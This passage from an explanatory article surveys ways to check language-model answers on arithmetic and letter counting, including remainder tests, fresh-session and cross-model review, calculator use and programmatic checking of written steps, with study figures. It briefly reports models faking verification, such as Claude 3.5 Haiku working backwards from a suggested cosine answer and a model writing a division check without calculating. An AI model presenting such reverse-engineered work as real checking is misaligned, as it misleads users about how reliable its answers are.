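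The remainder test for 9 is the digit-sum test used earlier. It works because 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so an error of 100 shifts the remainder by 1. Sato found that the most common errors in the largest Qwen2.5 model were multiples of ten up to 100. Checking the last digit catches none of these, the test for 9 misses only errors of exactly 90, and the test for 11 catches them all. The test for 9 also misses swapped digits, such as 10,441 for 10,414. Passing a remainder test is evidence, but not proof, that a product is right.

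Dividing the product by 82 is a complete check if the model actually does the division. But a model that can see both 10,314 and 127 could write "10,314 ÷ 82 = 127" without calculating anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with a cosine, working backwards from a suggested answer. Asking for 10,314 ÷ 82 without mentioning 127 is safer.

To count the e's in "seventeen", a model can write the word with one letter per line and a running count beside each e. It can then check the result by counting the letters that aren't e and subtracting that number from the total. The word has nine letters, of which five (s, v, n, t and n) aren't e, which leaves four. Comparing the two results can expose a slip in counting, but both rely on the same spelling. If the model leaves out an e when it spells the word, both methods will give three.

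### Review in a fresh session

A new chat removes the first answer and everything the model wrote around it. Tsui's blind-spot experiments suggest this would help, since models corrected errors in a user's message that they left alone in their own text. Tsui also reports the effect outside mathematics, with an average blind spot of 62.8% on tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects.

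Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the idea on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, divided equally between Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors. In one, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. Claude reviewed the pieces under four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors:

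| Where Claude reviewed the piece | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the piece | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The F1 score combines the two columns before it and is high only when both are. The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, Song also claimed a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from the first of three runs, and after excluding another run because its records might not be genuine model output.

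Even the comparison that held up is confounded by language. The fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions wrote theirs in Korean, and the matching program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. Every condition also missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a review that found no errors would be weak evidence that there were none.

Starting a new chat removes earlier answers from the text, such as GPT-Live-1's "three", but it doesn't change the model. Qwen 2.5 32B would still tend to count eleven items as twelve. For a short task, asking the original question again in the new chat, preferably in a different form, makes more sense than pasting in the old answer for approval.

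### Using another model

A second model can make different mistakes from the first. For a list of eleven items, Qwen 2.5 32B usually answers "twelve", which is too high, while nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's counting errors were too low. The two models would therefore rarely give the same wrong count for that list, and their disagreement would show that at least one of them was wrong.

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google review the same 30 pieces. To measure how similar two reviews were, Song divided the number of planted errors that both found by the number that at least one found. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude overlapped by 52% on average. A fresh Claude review and one in the original session overlapped by 60%, so changing the session didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found. Claude's overlap with GPT-5.4 was 46%,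 and its overlap with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was 37%, though a low overlap can also mean that one reviewer found few errors.

In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, so some errors were hard for both models.

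The gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, had an F1 score of 24.0%, lower than Claude's score from a single review of its own work. A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its knowledge. In 136 cases, the reviewers from OpenAI and Google apparently flagged a real tool or feature mentioned in the text as nonexistent.

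*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that having a model check solutions from another model family often helped more than having it check its own. Stronger models were worse than weaker ones at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families. The paper suggests that this is because models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

But models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice tests. One test had three wrong options per question, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. According to Song, they actually did so about 60% of the time. For two closely related Llama models, the rate was 97%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, and also when they were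 more accurate, so two of the best models may be less independent than one would hope.

A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without tools. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

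Voting would have helped someone who didn't know which of the 15 models were best, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't help. The models' average score was about 0.75, and only four beat the vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The researchers take this as a sign of collective knowledge, but 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the models' shared errors came from the questions themselves, a few of which referred to documents that the models hadn't received.

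These were legal questions that depend on remembered facts, so the 87% doesn't carry over to spelling or arithmetic.

### Calculators and code

A calculator is free of a model's bias towards certain numbers and its errors in carrying. Code has the same advantage for counting letters, so the Python expression "seventeen".count("e") always returns 4. The model may still fail to use the tool, or use it incorrectly.

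Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, let models decide for themselves whether to use a calculator. One test had 1,000 products of two to seven numbers, each with up to four digits. Another had 1,319 word problems with large numbers:

| Model | Products right | Calculator used | Word problems right | Calculator used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 61% | 65% | 31% |
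| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 59% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 29% | 11% | 51% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 2% | 97% |

The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored with fewer calculator calls, which shows how much the calculator contributed. On the products, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 54% with calls on a fifth of the problems. If all those calls gave the right answer, it got roughly 43% of the other problems right by itself. On a harder test, squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits, it could do practically none without the calculator. Its score almost exactly matched the share of problems on which it made calls: 21% with calls on a fifth of the problems, 80% with calls on four fifths and 100% with calls on all of them.

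Mistral's low score on the products shows what happens when a model doesn't call the tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied this failure with 4,000 sums that ranged from simple addition to multi-digit multiplication. Each model first tried every sum ten times without a calculator. If it made even one mistake, the researchers counted the calculator as necessary for that model. Then they made a calculator available:

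| Model | Used the calculator when it was necessary | Used it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% of 578 sums | 45% of 3,422 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% of 834 | 15% of 3,166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% of 1,623 | 14% of 2,377 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% of 2,085 | 31% of 1,915 |

Llama 3.2 3B used a calculator more often for sums it could reliably do than for those it couldn't. Cheng and colleagues count unnecessary and missing calls together, and report mismatches of 26.5% to 54.0%. Missing calls matter more to a user because they can leave a wrong answer in place, while an unnecessary call usually just takes a little extra time.

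Probes could often predict from a model's activations whether it needed the calculator. Most mismatches arose because the model didn't act on this information, much as in the letter-counting errors described earlier.

Whether a model calls a tool also depends on the instructions. In an experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma 3 model never called the calculator under the prompt written for Qwen3 models, so the researchers wrote it a different one. Models also use tools too little on some tasks and too much on others. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) found that models tended to underuse tools in medical calculations and relied on what they remembered. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models called tools 0.93 times on average even on simple problems. Unnecessary calls can lower scores, which fell on these problems by 3.29% to 14.49% on average, depending on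 the type of model.

A model can also give the tool the wrong input. It might enter 127 × 28 instead of 127 × 82, or ask Python to count the letter "s" in "Seventeen" and get 0, because Python treats "S" and "s" as different characters. In both cases the tool calculates correctly, but the result doesn't answer the original question. A model can also misread or miscopy a correct result, for example by writing 10,314 when the calculator shows 10,414.

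Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such failures can be common in weak models. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for every product and got none right, but it would have scored 13% if it had called the calculator for only a fifth of them. The researchers attribute this to the model failing to integrate the calculator into its answers, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it gave the calculator bad inputs or misread the results. On the large squares, only about six in ten of Mistral's calls led to a right answer.

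Even models that used the calculator well got over a third of the word problems wrong, because they still had to choose the right calculation. Calling the calculator more often didn't solve this. When a small classifier trained on Gemma 3 27B's activations decided when to use the calculator, the call rate on the word problems fell from 94% to 29% and accuracy rose from 56% to 59%.

For a letter count or a multiplication, a user can explicitly ask for code or a calculator, then check the input and output in the record of the tool call. Ma and Zhang's comparison suggested that writing code without running it is not enough. A chatbot can also fail to use available help. For example, ChatGPT's voice mode handled the "seventeen" question itself instead of passing it to a stronger model.

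### Checking written steps by machine

Software can also check the working that a model has written. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a model translates a chain of thought into a form that a program can run. The program recalculates every sum, checks that each step uses only earlier facts or results, and tests whether the solution meets the problem's conditions. A language model judges only the parts that a program can't check. If the software finds an error, it reports the faulty step so that the original model can revise it.

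The translation could hide errors if the translating model changed the problem to fit the solution, perhaps by leaving out a condition that the solution broke. So another model call first extracts the facts and conditions from the problem without seeing the reasoning. This applies the principle of fresh-session review to one part of the check. Zhong and colleagues report higher accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and family-relationship puzzles, though the system still depends on a correct translation.

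Correct sums don't guarantee a correct solution. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, had Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, solve the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, of which it got 27.8% right. In 67.1% of the failed solutions, every equation was true. One problem concerns ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model wrote:

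16 × 3 = 48
48 − 3 = 45
45 − 4 = 41
2 × 41 = 82

A calculator would confirm all four lines. The mistake is the decision to multiply the eggs by three, which checking the arithmetic can't reveal. Hegde's detector, which combined equation checks with other features of the written solution, flagged 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, a lower rate than the 18.3% of correct solutions it flagged.

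Hegde then tried a different kind of check, which turns the steps into a small program, changes one number in the question and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. With eggs at $5 instead of $2, the steps above predict 5 × 41 = $205. The model answered $450, so the steps failed the test. (The right answer is $45.)

This check was possible for 847 of the questions, and the model's original answers to 31.6% of them were right. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were right. But the check rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, partly because a weak model can solve the original problem and then fail the changed one. A wrong plan can also pass if the model uses it both times.

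The 67.1% figure comes from one old, weak model on word problems. A plain multiplication involves hardly any planning, so checking the equations should catch more of the errors. But a checker that tested only the written equations would still pass the earlier invented working for 127 × 82, which left out the faulty addition. In letter counting, the equivalent of a wrong plan would be correctly counting the e's in "seventy" when the question asked for something else.

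Finding an error also doesn't supply the right answer. Hegde had the model retry the solutions that the detector flagged. The earlier break-even condition then applies to the flagged answers alone. With a fix rate of f and a break rate of b, retrying raises accuracy only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds

b / (f + b)

The detector flagged 540 solutions, and 87.6% of them were wrong, but retries fixed only about 12.3% of wrong answers. Even if all 540 had been wrong, retrying them would have fixed only about 66, or 5% of the test. None of Hegde's retry methods produced a statistically significant gain. A calculator can give a retry the correct result for a wrong sum, but fixing a wrong plan takes a person or a model that reads the question differently.
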